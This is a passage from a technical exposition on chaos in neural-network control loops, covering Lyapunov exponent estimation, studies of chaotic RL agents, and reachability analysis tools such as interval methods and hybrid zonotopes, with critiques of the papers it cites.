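A closed loop with $n$ state variables has $n$ exponents, which together form its spectrum. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, defines them through the Jacobian $M(k)$, the matrix that turns a tiny displacement before step $k$ into the displacement after it. Over $m$ steps, the product $M(m)\cdots M(1)$ deforms a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid. The exponents are the long-run growth rates of its axes:

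$$\lambda_i=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{1}{m}\ln\sigma_i(m)$$

Here $\sigma_i(m)$ is the factor by which the $i$-th longest axis has stretched or shrunk. The sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of volume.

Simply following $n$ displacements does not work, because nearly all of them soon turn towards the fastest-growing direction and become indistinguishable. Benettin and colleagues published a remedy in 1980:

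1. Start with $n$ tiny displacements at right angles to one another.
2. Run the closed loop for a few steps from the original state and from each displaced state, and see what has become of the displacements.
3. Make them perpendicular again by subtracting from each one the part that lies along the earlier ones. Record their lengths, then shrink or stretch them back to the original size.
4. Repeat many times. For each displacement, add up the logarithms of the growth factors and divide by the number of steps.

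Suppose one step turns $(x,y)$ into $(2x+y,\ y/4)$. The displacement $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, and $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,\ 0.25)$, which already points mostly along the first. Subtracting the part along the first leaves $(0,\ 0.25)$. The growth factors are 2 and 1/4, so the exponents are 0.69 and −1.39. Their sum is −0.69, so areas halve at every step.

The largest exponent measures only the fastest error growth, and a large chaotic network can have many independent directions in which errors grow. Clark derived the full spectrum of exponents for large random recurrent networks and showed that the dimension of the chaotic attractor grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

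### Chaos that nobody designed

Young and Pugeault believe that their 2024 study was the first to estimate such spectra for trained deep networks in continuous control. Besides TD3, they tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains with an entropy bonus, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains on trajectories simulated by that model. The seven simulated tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. They trained each algorithm on each task with three random seeds and estimated the spectrum from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps, using displacements of 0.0001 that they made perpendicular again every 10 steps.

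All three algorithms produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents on the four walking and running tasks. On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small errors died out, while Dreamer V3 was weakly chaotic. Dreamer V3's largest exponent on the walking task was 0.161 per step, so an error of 0.0001 would grow to order one in about 57 steps.

The chaos came from the closed loop, where feeding the plant's state back through the trained network made errors grow. The SAC and TD3 policies have no memory, so they can't be chaotic by themselves, and the largest exponent was zero on every task when the controller took no action. An engineer who examined the network and the robot's body separately would have missed the chaos.

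Young and Pugeault attribute the difference between tasks to the rewards. The simple tasks reward the agent for holding the system at a fixed position, and a policy that does so also corrects small errors. A walking reward constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed, so it gives the agent no incentive to correct errors in its knees and ankles.

### Training the sensitivity away

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Its learned model is partly random, so repeated forecasts from one state differ. They generated three forecasts at a time, each 15 steps long, and penalised their spread:

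$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{Dreamer}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_t)+\operatorname{Var}(H_t)\big]$$

$S_t$ is the set of predicted states at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the set of the model's internal states. The spread is a proxy for the exponent, which would be much slower to compute during training. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task | Reward | With penalty | Largest exponent | With penalty |
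|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Pole balancing | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Pole swing-up | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
| Walker, standing | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker, walking | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
| Walker, running | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
| Cheetah, running | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

The penalty made only the point-mass agent non-chaotic, and in the swing-up task the exponent rose. Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation in the other six tasks. The penalised agent received clearly more reward than the original in four of them, including swing-up. The two versions received about the same reward in the standing walker task, where the exponent had fallen furthest of the six. A lower exponent is therefore a poor substitute for a noise test. The exponent measures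 how vanishingly small errors grow or shrink around an undisturbed path, whereas sensor noise is larger and arrives at every step.

Their follow-up changes the reward instead. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, run a trained agent from 128 starts, keep the run with the highest reward as a reference, and then retrain the agent to follow it. At each step they find the reference observation closest to the agent's current one and take the observation after it as the target. If the agent's next observation lies at a distance $d$ from the target, it earns

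$$\hat r=\frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2+1}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how fast the reward falls with distance. Unlike the walking reward, this one constrains everything the agent observes.

With SAC, the largest exponent fell by a factor of about 8 to 56 across three walker and three humanoid tasks. Rewards stayed similar on the walker and rose by an average of 9 per cent on the humanoid, which had sometimes fallen over before retraining. With PPO, another widely used algorithm, no exponent fell by more than a factor of about 3, less than the tenfold reduction the paper claims, and the estimate for the walking task rose slightly. PPO had never learned to control the humanoid. Its rewards there were below 100, and retraining reduced them further. Yet its humanoid exponents were among the lowest in the study, probably because a robot lying on the floor is insensitive to small errors.

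All the exponents remained slightly positive, but this may not mean that the retrained agents are still chaotic. If two runners move at slightly different constant speeds, the gap between them grows in proportion to time, and the true exponent is zero. But if the gap grows thirtyfold over 1,000 steps, the estimated exponent is $\ln(30)/1000$, or 0.0034, the same as for the retrained SAC agent on the humanoid walking task.

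This kind of training could remove the irregular motion that some agents need to get unstuck. The reference run earned the most reward, so it is unlikely to include a long attempt to escape a corner.

### Trained networks that settle into cycles

Other experiments found that training removes chaos. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games, using three network designs and two training methods. When an episode ended, the environment restarted but the agent kept its memory. After a few episodes, the agent's memory and its surroundings settled into a repeating cycle. If Li and colleagues disturbed either one, the agent soon returned to the cycle. Lyapunov exponents estimated over 1,000 steps were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones.

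The restarts may explain much of the contrast with the walkers. Li and colleagues compare the restarts to regular kicks that synchronize a system with friction. A restart also erases any difference that has built up in the agent's surroundings, whereas a robot in service has no such restarts.

*How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, 2020) found no chaos in recurrent networks that generate text by feeding each word back as the next input. Every run ended in a repeating sequence of words, although in one design the sequence reached an average length of about 4,000 words. Learning and memory don't make chaos inevitable, so engineers have to test each closed loop for chaos under its operating conditions.

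### What a positive exponent rules out

A positive exponent does limit prediction. If the starting error is $\delta_0$ and the largest acceptable error is $\Delta$, a forecast lasts for about

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

steps, and tools that follow whole sets of states face the same growth. Young and Pugeault extend their case against chaotic controllers from the path to the reward. They treat the sequence of rewards as a trajectory with an exponent of its own, which was positive on the walking and running tasks, and conclude that nobody can guarantee worst-case performance.

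A small example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a robot receives a reward of $1-x/10$ at each step, where $x$ is the chaotic signal from the logistic map. Rewards from neighbouring starting points diverge at the same rate as the signals, so the reward exponent is also $\ln 2$. But $x$ stays between 0 and 1, so the total reward over 1,000 steps is always between 900 and 1,000.

Young and Pugeault's own results include a milder case, in which Dreamer V3 had a positive state exponent but a negative reward exponent on the two pole tasks. The cart and pole kept moving unpredictably within a region where the rewards were high.

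### Forecasting the spread of rewards instead

The statistics of many runs may be predictable even when no single run is. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of future reward from each state, rather than only the average, as standard value learning does. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that this suits chaotic systems.

Their argument compares two bounds. Let $K_R$ be the most that the reward can change per unit change in state, $K_f$ the most that one step can magnify a difference between states, and $\gamma$ a discount factor just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For the discounted reward $G_T$ over $T$ steps,

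$$|G_T(s_1)-G_T(s_2)|\le K_R\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma K_f)^t\,\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$$

In a chaotic system $\gamma K_f$ normally exceeds 1, so this bound grows exponentially with $T$. For the distribution $Z$ of future reward they prove

$$W_1\big(Z(s_1),Z(s_2)\big)\le\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$$

provided that $\gamma K_P<1$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. $K_P$ is the most that one step can magnify this distance.

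The theorem helps only if $K_P$ is much smaller than $K_f$. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equal in a deterministic system with perfect observations, so the theorem doesn't help with a deterministic chaotic controller. They expect the noise in most practical systems to make $K_P$ smaller. But noise that is simply added to the next state affects both distributions equally, so $W_1$ is still the distance between the two noise-free states, and $K_P$ equals $K_f$ however strong the noise is. Noise can bring the distributions together over many steps, but the theorem requires its condition to hold for each single step.

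Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared DQN, which learns average returns, with QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of returns. QR-DQN had little or no advantage when the task was to steady the logistic map or a similar two-dimensional map. It did better than DQN when a weak swimmer had to use swirling currents to reach a goal, because the agent could not remove the chaos. PPO, which learns a randomised policy directly, converged in about a fifth of the time and matched or beat both on every task except the logistic map.

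An accurate distribution of returns could support a claim such as "99 per cent of runs earn at least 900". But QR-DQN's distribution is a network's estimate, so an engineer would still have to check the claim against fresh runs. The claim also would not set a minimum for what the remaining 1 per cent earn.

### A negative sum does not prove containment

A linear saddle is a simple counterexample to Young and Pugeault's rule that a positive largest exponent with a negative sum means bounded chaos:

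$$\dot x=x,\qquad \dot y=-2y$$

The system $\dot x = x$, $\dot y = -2y$ has solutions $x(t)=x_0e^{t}$ and $y(t)=y_0e^{-2t}$, so its Lyapunov exponents are +1 and −2, and their sum is −1. Areas therefore shrink like $e^{-t}$, but every trajectory with $x_0\neq0$ goes to infinity. A small square of starting states stretches into an ever longer and thinner strip, and the far end of the strip eventually leaves any bounded safe set.

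The Kaplan–Yorke formula estimates an attractor's dimension from its Lyapunov exponents. It gives 1.5 for the saddle, which has no chaotic attractor. Both the formula and the rule that Young and Pugeault use assume that an attractor exists.

The Hénon map, a standard example of chaos in two dimensions, shows that even the same negative sum can accompany both confinement and escape:

$$x'=1-1.4x^2+y,\qquad y'=0.3x$$

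Each step reduces every area in the plane to 30 per cent of its previous size, so the Lyapunov exponents sum to $\ln 0.3$, about −1.2, from any starting point. A trajectory from $(0,0)$ stays near the origin, but from $(2,0)$, $x$ goes to −4.6, then about −28, then about −1,100. *Emerging attractors and the transition from dissipative to conservative dynamics* (2008) reports that trajectories from most starting points diverge in a related version of the map.

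Hénon proved that trajectories from suitable starting points stay within a bounded region, and the proof did not depend on chaos. Benedicks, in *Non uniformly hyperbolic dynamics*, recounts that Hénon proved an attractor exists but had only numerical evidence that nearby trajectories on it separate. Chaos at Hénon's parameter values has been much harder to establish. Galias and Tucker, in *Is the Hénon attractor chaotic?*, found stable short cycles at parameter values extremely close to his. Hénon's attractor might itself be a stable cycle, and they conclude that computing trajectories could not settle the question in practice.

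The walkers also show that a negative sum of Lyapunov exponents does not guarantee a bounded state. The torso's horizontal position is one of the 18 numbers in a walker's state, and its distance from the start grows without limit as the walker keeps running. This is harmless when an engineer is studying the gait and can leave the position out, but the position matters if, for example, the track ends at a staircase.

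### Why an estimate is not a proof

A Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinite time, so a finite run can only estimate it. For the logistic map $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$, each step from $x$ multiplies a tiny error by $|4-8x|$. Starting from 0.3, the average logarithm of this factor is 0.47 after one step, 0.09 after three and 0.41 after four, while the long-run value is 0.69. Longer runs help, but a trajectory may look chaotic for a very long time before it settles into a cycle. *Scenarios for the Creation of Hyperchaotic Attractors of 3D Maps* (2020) notes that nobody can be sure an attractor observed in the Hénon map is not temporary behavior of this kind.

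The estimated exponent also depends on which starting states are sampled. At the fixed point 0 of the logistic map, errors grow fourfold per step, so the exponent there is $\ln 4$, twice the typical value, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. Young and Pugeault also report interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the measurements. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a verifier needs the worst case.

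Even an exact exponent can mislead, because it describes only infinitesimal errors. Clark mentions spiking networks with "stable chaos", in which tiny disturbances die out but removing a single pulse changes all the later activity. *Examples on Perron effects in autonomous discrete systems* (2014) constructs smooth one-dimensional systems with unstable trajectories whose exponents are negative, and stable trajectories whose exponents are positive.

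Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, try to turn exponents into a certificate. They use the finite-time exponent $\sigma(s,T)$, the average rate at which the fastest-growing error from state $s$ grows over $T$ steps. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is its largest value in a convex region, then any two starts $a$ and $b$ in that region satisfy

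$$\lVert\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)\rVert\le e^{\sigma_{\max}T}\lVert b-a\rVert$$

where $\Phi$ gives the state after $T$ steps. With $\sigma_{\max}=0.1$ and $T=50$, for example, no error can grow more than about 148-fold.

This guarantee holds if the system is smooth and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the true maximum. But Nasir and Zenati calculate $\sigma$ by comparing runs from neighbouring points on a grid, which may miss a higher value between grid points. Their agents also choose from a short list of actions. At a boundary where the choice switches from left to right, two runs can separate no matter how close together they start, so no finite $\sigma_{\max}$ exists.

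They also interpret high exponents around an obstacle as a protective barrier, but neighbouring paths separate just as fast when one misses the obstacle and the other hits it. The maps of $\sigma$ can help decide where to look for problems, and a verifier would then need bounds that hold between grid points.

### A smooth curve that looks like chaos

Rounding can create the appearance of chaos where none exists. Capiński and Simó (2011), in *Computer Assisted Proof for Normally Hyperbolic Invariant Manifolds*, studied a version of the logistic map whose parameter $a$ slowly rises and falls:

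$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha \pmod 1,\qquad x'=1-a(\theta)\,x^2,\qquad a(\theta)=1.31+0.3\sin 2\pi\theta$$

With $\alpha\approx0.0031$, a full cycle of $\theta$ takes about 324 steps. In double precision (about 16 decimal digits), the plotted points scatter over a wide area like a chaotic attractor, but with about 40 digits they lie on two smooth curves.

If $a$ were constant, $x$ could alternate between two values. This alternation attracts nearby trajectories when $a$ is below 1.25 and repels them when it is above. As $a$ moves between 1.01 and 1.61, errors grow for just over half of each cycle and shrink for the rest. Overall they shrink more than they grow, so the exponent for $x$ is about −0.127. During the growing phase, errors increase by a factor of more than $10^{24}$. In exact arithmetic they stay small, because the preceding phase has shrunk them by a factor of about $10^{42}$. But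 a computer that stores 16 digits can't track errors that small. Rounding introduces errors of about $10^{-16}$, which then grow until they are visible.

Capiński and Simó proved that the smooth attractor exists. They placed 168 small parallelograms in a narrow band around the suspected curve and ran the map backwards, so that attraction towards the curve became expansion away from it. A computer then checked that the images of the parallelograms stretched across one another in the way needed to prove that the band contains an invariant curve. The proof used 128-bit arithmetic with strict bounds on every rounding error and took 16 seconds on a laptop.

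The proof applies to the exact map, without rounding. If a robot used this map as its controller in double precision, its signal would wander, because rounding is part of the program that drives the motors. A safety proof for the robot would have to include the rounding errors. If the robot relied on the wandering to escape from corners, it could lose that ability on a more precise processor.

### How sensor input can switch chaos off

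A recurrent controller constantly receives sensor readings, which can change its Lyapunov exponents. The conditional Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two copies of a network separate when they start with slightly different memories but receive identical input. If it is negative, the copies converge, at least for that input and from nearby starts. Incremental input-to-state stability is stronger because it requires convergence for all inputs and all starts.

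*Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2024) calculates this exponent for large random networks in which only a fraction $p$ of the neurons receives the input. Strong input pushes those neurons to the flat ends of their response curves, where small differences have almost no effect. The remaining neurons stay responsive and can sustain the chaos.

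In one network with strong connections ($g=3$), sufficiently strong input to 60 per cent of the neurons made the Lyapunov exponent negative, but with input to 40 per cent it stayed positive however strong the input. The share of neurons that must receive input to make the exponent negative depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. The paper's formula puts this threshold at about 44 per cent for the $g=3$ network and about 7 per cent for a weakly chaotic one with $g=1.5$.

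We therefore can't tell whether a reservoir is chaotic in use from the strength of its connections alone. A robot's network might be orderly while its sensors are busy and chaotic when they are quiet, so measurements from normal operation may not apply when the robot is stuck. More worryingly, a robot that needs chaos to escape could lose it when wedged against a wall, because its contact sensors may send a strong, constant signal that suppresses the chaos.

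Takasu and Aoyagi's result suggests connecting those sensors, as a precaution, to fewer neurons than the threshold. But their theory covers very large random networks whose input does not depend on what the network does. A robot's actions change its sensor readings, so the designer would still have to measure the exponent of the whole closed loop with the robot against the wall.

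## How far ahead can reachability tools follow a chaotic system?

Reachability tools follow whole sets of states, but chaos stretches a set just as fast as it separates two trajectories, so the computed set eventually becomes too wide to prove anything useful. Better software can reduce only the part of this growth that comes from the tool, not the part that comes from the system.

### Forwards from the start, backwards from the danger

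Let $f$ be the rule that takes the closed loop from one state to the next. If the robot starts somewhere in a set $X_0$, its forward reachable sets are

$$R_0=X_0,\qquad R_{t+1}=f(R_t)$$

Computing these sets exactly usually takes too long, so most tools compute over-approximations, which are guaranteed to contain the true sets. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses them to check that a controller avoids unsafe states and reaches its goal. A controller that fails the check may still be safe, because the unsafe states in the over-approximation may all be ones the system can't reach.

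Backward reachability starts from a target set and finds every state that leads into it after a given number of steps. These are the starting states to rule out if the target is a set of crashes, or the ones that succeed if the target is a way out of a trap.

The robot needs a signal above 0.9 to get away from the wall. In the logistic map, any value between about 0.342 and 0.658 produces such a signal one step later. Two steps before the signal, the values that lead to it form two intervals, from about 0.094 to 0.208 and from 0.792 to 0.906. Each further step back doubles the number of intervals, because the map folds the unit interval over on itself. The starting values that produce the required signal at step ten form 512 separate intervals, so even an exact backward calculation soon becomes unwieldy.

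### How a set passes through a ReLU network

Many verification tools specialise in networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number $z$, then outputs $\max(0,z)$. A set with flat sides still has flat sides after the weighted sum, so that step is easy to apply. Applying the maximum takes more care.

The tool first finds bounds $\alpha\le z\le\beta$ that hold for every state in the set. If $\alpha\ge0$, the unit passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $\beta\le0$, it outputs zero. If $\alpha<0<\beta$, the unit is undecided. It is on for some states and off for others, so it bends the set along the line $z=0$.

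An exact tool keeps both pieces, so $k$ undecided units can produce up to $2^k$ pieces. A faster tool replaces the unit's bent graph with the triangle whose corners are $(\alpha,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(\beta,\beta)$. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=3$, for example, a state with $z=0$ produces an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. The tool has to account for these extra outputs in all its later calculations.

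The tool also has to track which action belongs to which state. Suppose a controller chooses $u=-x$ and the plant moves to $x+u/2$, so $x$ halves at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, a tool that stores only the ranges of $x$ and $u$ includes the impossible pair $x=1$, $u=1$, and computes that $x$ could reach 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

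Everett and colleagues avoid most of this error by bounding the network's output above and below with linear functions of the measured state. When they also split the starting set into smaller parts, their computed sets had one-fifth the excess of an earlier method's and took 1/150 of the computing time. They applied the method to a system with 270 state variables, but their controllers had no memory.

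### Growth that the tool adds

Some of the error comes from the wrapping effect, which occurs when a tool encloses the reachable set in a simple shape, then treats everything in that shape as reachable at the next step. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) illustrates this with a classic example, a square of side 0.1 that rotates around the origin without changing size. Suppose a tool stores only upright boxes and draws a new one after each eighth of a turn. Each box must enclose the previous one turned by 45 degrees, so it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. After one full turn, the computed box is 1.6 wide, sixteen times the width of the true square.

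The effect can make a stable system look violently unstable. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a signal filter with the rule

$$x_n=1.8\,x_{n-1}-0.9\,x_{n-2}+\text{input}$$

The filter's output settles near 14 and varies slightly with its input. But when Revol computes it with intervals, the interval's width exceeds $10^{170}$ by step 500. In the real filter, a deviation is present in both earlier values, so the subtraction partly cancels it. Interval arithmetic stores the two ranges separately and has to add their widths, so the computed width grows about 2.2-fold per step while a true deviation shrinks by about 5 per cent. An engineer who saw only the computed widths might estimate the filter's exponent at +0.79 per step, when it is −0.05.

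A standard remedy is Lohner's method, which stores the set in coordinates that turn with it. Zhang and Yap tested it on the rotating square, using small upright boxes to display the result. They needed 85 boxes at every stage of the turn with Lohner's method, but the number kept rising with the simple method.

How a programmer writes a formula can matter as much as the shape. If interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $1-x$ as unrelated quantities, each step of the logistic map multiplies the computed width by four, although true errors only double on average. From a start uncertain by a millionth, the computed interval spans the whole range after ten steps instead of about twenty. The tool also can't confirm that the state stays between 0 and 1, because it maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto 0 to 4, and then onto −48 to 16. Writing the same rule as $1-(2x-1)^2$, in which $x$ appears only once,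 removes the problem, and interval arithmetic then maps the interval from 0 to 1 exactly onto itself.

Rotating coordinates don't help when the true set is curved. In another of Zhang and Yap's examples, $x$ stays constant while $y$ grows at the rate $x^2$. A line of starting states from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ becomes a parabola after one unit of time. Any convex shape that contains both ends of the parabola also contains the point $(0,1)$ halfway between them, which differs from every reachable state by about 0.62 or more in at least one coordinate. To follow the curve, Zhang and Yap covered it with small boxes, using 213 at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at 0.02. Chaotic systems fold sets repeatedly, so a single convex enclosure soon contains many states that the system can't reach. *Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (Xue, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) lists more flexible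 shapes that reduce wrapping, including Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes, whose boundaries can curve.

Tool error also depends on how often the controller acts, because the tool adds some error at every control step and a faster controller takes more steps in the same time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) examines a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Faster control usually keeps an aircraft closer to its line, but earlier analyses verified a smaller area of the state space as the control rate rose. The paper instead analyses a controller that acts continuously, approximating the network by a separate linear rule in each region, with a bound on the error.

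### Growth that no tool can remove

Now suppose that a tool adds no error of its own. A set of width $\delta$ still grows to roughly $\delta e^{\lambda T}$ after time $T$. If $D$ is the safety margin, the greatest width at which the set still avoids the danger, the proof fails once $\delta e^{\lambda T}=D$. The horizon is therefore

$$T\approx\frac1\lambda\ln\frac D\delta$$

This is the formula for how long a point forecast lasts, with the safety margin in place of the largest acceptable error. With $\lambda=0.5$ per second, $\delta=0.01$ and $D=1$, the horizon is about 9.2 seconds. Making the starting box ten times smaller adds only 4.6 seconds.

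AMOS-WD06, the six-legged walking robot, took about 14 seconds to free a hind leg from the bigger hole. With the same $\delta$ and $D$, a perfect tool could follow the robot's search for a way out over those 14 seconds only if the Lyapunov exponent of the combined system of robot and hole were below about 0.33 per second.

Disturbances shorten the horizon further, and measuring the start more accurately can't make up for them. If a disturbance widens the set by $\varepsilon$ per second, the width becomes

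$$\delta e^{\lambda T}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\big(e^{\lambda T}-1\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the same $\lambda$ as before, the set reaches a width of 1 after 7.9 seconds even if the engineer knows the starting state exactly.

The formula is also optimistic because $\lambda$ is a long-run average, but a proof must cover the worst case. Many tools therefore use $\mu$, the largest instantaneous growth rate anywhere in the region, which can be much larger than $\lambda$.

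The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection and a standard example of chaos, show how close real tools come to the ideal. Their largest exponent is roughly 0.9 per unit of time. If the enclosure's width came only from rounding errors of about $10^{-15}$, it would take about 40 time units to grow to the size of the attractor. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) reports that the enclosure computed by CAPD, an established tool, blew up after 25 time units in double precision.

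Wider starting sets are harder to follow. Zhang and Yap started the Lorenz equations from a box 0.002 wide in each coordinate. After one time unit, a simple method without rotating coordinates gave a box more than 450 wide, while CAPD and a similar tool, VNODE-LP, gave one about 0.08 wide. After four time units, CAPD and VNODE-LP had both failed, but Zhang and Yap's new method produced a box at most 0.22 wide in under 13 seconds. Growth at the average rate would have widened the starting box to about 0.07, so most of the stretching in that result was probably real. Their program uses machine precision, and they leave an arbitrary-precision version for later.

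The robot may still be safe after the horizon ends. For the logistic map, the true reachable set from starting values between 0.3 and 0.300001 fills the whole interval from 0 to 1 after 22 steps, then stops growing. A perfect tool would return that interval at every later step. The interval would still contain the signal but would be too wide to predict it.

### Why smaller pieces cost so much

Cutting the starting set into small pieces and following each one separately can extend the horizon. Xue and colleagues observe that the wrapping effect depends strongly on the size of the starting set, so smaller pieces reduce both the tool's error and the initial width that the system stretches. The drawback is that the tool has to follow many pieces.

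To end with a width of $\varepsilon$, a piece must start with a width of about $\varepsilon e^{-\mu T}$. If the starting box has $n$ dimensions and its widest side is $w$, Zhang and Yap prove that their method needs at most on the order of

$$N=\left(\frac{2\,w\,e^{\mu T}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

pieces. At a growth rate of 0.5 per second, extending the horizon by 4.6 seconds takes pieces ten times smaller. That means 10 times as many for a single uncertain variable and 10,000 times as many for four, such as the positions and speeds of two carts. If the contents of eight memory units are uncertain too, the factor is $10^{12}$.

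Designers can avoid some of this cutting by always starting the controller with the same memory, since a dimension with no uncertainty doesn't need to be cut. A better tool could also cut only along the directions in which the system stretches. This might help with a robot that has one positive exponent, but less with a large chaotic network, where Clark found that the number of active dimensions grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

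Zhang and Yap cover only the boundary of the set, which has one dimension fewer than the set itself. Trajectories of a differential equation can't cross, so states that start inside the boundary stay inside it. This was much faster on some of their longer runs. The method fails for rules that merge different states. In the logistic map, 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, but 0.5, which lies between them, leads to 1. A tool that followed only the two ends would miss every value above 0.84. Before using this method on a digital controller and its plant, engineers would therefore have to check that the two together never merge different states.

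### Following a controller with memory

A recurrent network makes the calculation harder because the tool has to carry a set of memory states from step to step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reviews several approaches. One is unrolling, which copies the network for every time step and joins the copies into one large network without memory. Existing tools can then analyse it, but a controller with eight units becomes a network of 800 units over 100 steps.

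Invariant inference avoids the copies by finding bounds on the memory that hold at every step and using them in a smaller network without memory. It works better on long runs, but the bounds may be too loose to give a conclusive result. Star sets carry the memory forward directly. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear inequalities that restrict the weights. When a ReLU unit splits the set, the tool adds an inequality to each part.

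*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, describes several leading tools that now accept recurrent networks, including α,β-CROWN, which won; PyRAT, which came third; and NNV, which uses star sets. But the competition tests what a network can output for a given set of inputs. A robot's outputs change its later inputs, so passing such a test doesn't prove anything about the closed loop.

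Zhang and Xu do analyse the closed loop. They represent each set as a hybrid zonotope:

$$\{\,c+G^c\xi^c+G^b\xi^b:\ \xi^c\in[-1,1]^{n_g},\ \xi^b\in\{-1,1\}^{n_b},\ A^c\xi^c+A^b\xi^b=b\,\}$$

The vector $c$ is the centre, and the columns of $G^c$ and $G^b$ are directions in which the set extends. The numbers in $\xi^c$ vary continuously, while each number in $\xi^b$ takes one of two values, so one formula can describe a set made of many separate flat-sided pieces. The equations in the last part limit which combinations of these numbers are allowed. When the tool joins a set of memory states to a set of plant states, it uses these equations to keep only pairs that come from the same starting state. Without them, the joined set would include pairs of memory and plant states that never occur together.

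The same calculation stores each starting state with the state it leads to. An engineer can restrict the starting states and read off the matching final states to get the forward reachable set, or restrict the final states and read off the matching starting states to get the backward reachable set.

### Two carts over 0.4 seconds

Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. The original controller used repeated optimisation to bring the carts to rest. Zhang and Xu trained a recurrent network with 8 memory units to imitate this controller and another with 4 units to imitate the carts. They computed the reachable sets at five moments 0.1 seconds apart, counting the start as step 1. At the start, each cart's position was uncertain by 0.5 and its speed by 0.25.

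Each undecided ReLU adds one switch, four continuous variables and three equations to the description of the set.

| Step | Time since start | Undecided ReLUs | Switch settings, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 9 | 512 |

By step 5 the nine undecided units have added 36 continuous variables and 27 equations. The description grows only in proportion to the number of undecided units, which is an advantage over storing every piece separately. But checking whether a set touches a danger zone requires solving an optimisation problem that includes all the switches, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches.

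To limit the computation, Zhang and Xu let the user set a maximum number of switches. The tool ranks the undecided units by the area of their triangles, $-\alpha\beta/2$, and treats only the largest exactly. The sets for the carts were exact with nine switches, and with two they were larger but still contained the exact sets. Zhang and Xu also ran the calculation backwards from a small unsafe region and found all the starting states that reach it at step 5, which would help trace a fault.

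The carts are an easy case, because their controller was designed to settle them. If the count kept rising by about two units per step, ten seconds of motion would involve roughly 200 undecided units. Chaos would probably make the count rise faster, because the set crosses the switching lines of more units as it stretches. The chaotic reservoir that Matsuki and colleagues trained has 256 neurons and ran for up to 200 steps. Its neurons also use the smooth tanh function, which a hybrid zonotope can only approximate.

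Two assumptions further limit what the example proves. The memory starts at zero, which is reasonable when a robot has just been switched on but not when it has been running for an hour and gets stuck. The sets also describe the trained model of the carts. To apply the result to real carts, an engineer would need a bound on the difference between the model and the carts, and the tool would add that bound at every step.

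### Estimating the set from simulated runs

Engineers can avoid this algebra by simulating many runs and using the final states to estimate the reachable set. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) examines how many runs a given accuracy requires. An accuracy of $r$ means that every reachable state lies within distance $r$ of the estimate, and every state in the estimate lies within $r$ of a reachable state.

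This is stricter than the usual statistical guarantee, which limits the probability of ending outside the estimate. A thin spike in the reachable set might contain only one run in a million and still reach the stairs. An estimate that left out the spike would have a tiny probability of error but would miss that a run can reach the stairs.

For a starting set with the volume of a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, the required number of runs scales as

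$$N\sim\frac{1}{\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\mu T}R}{r}\right)^{n}$$

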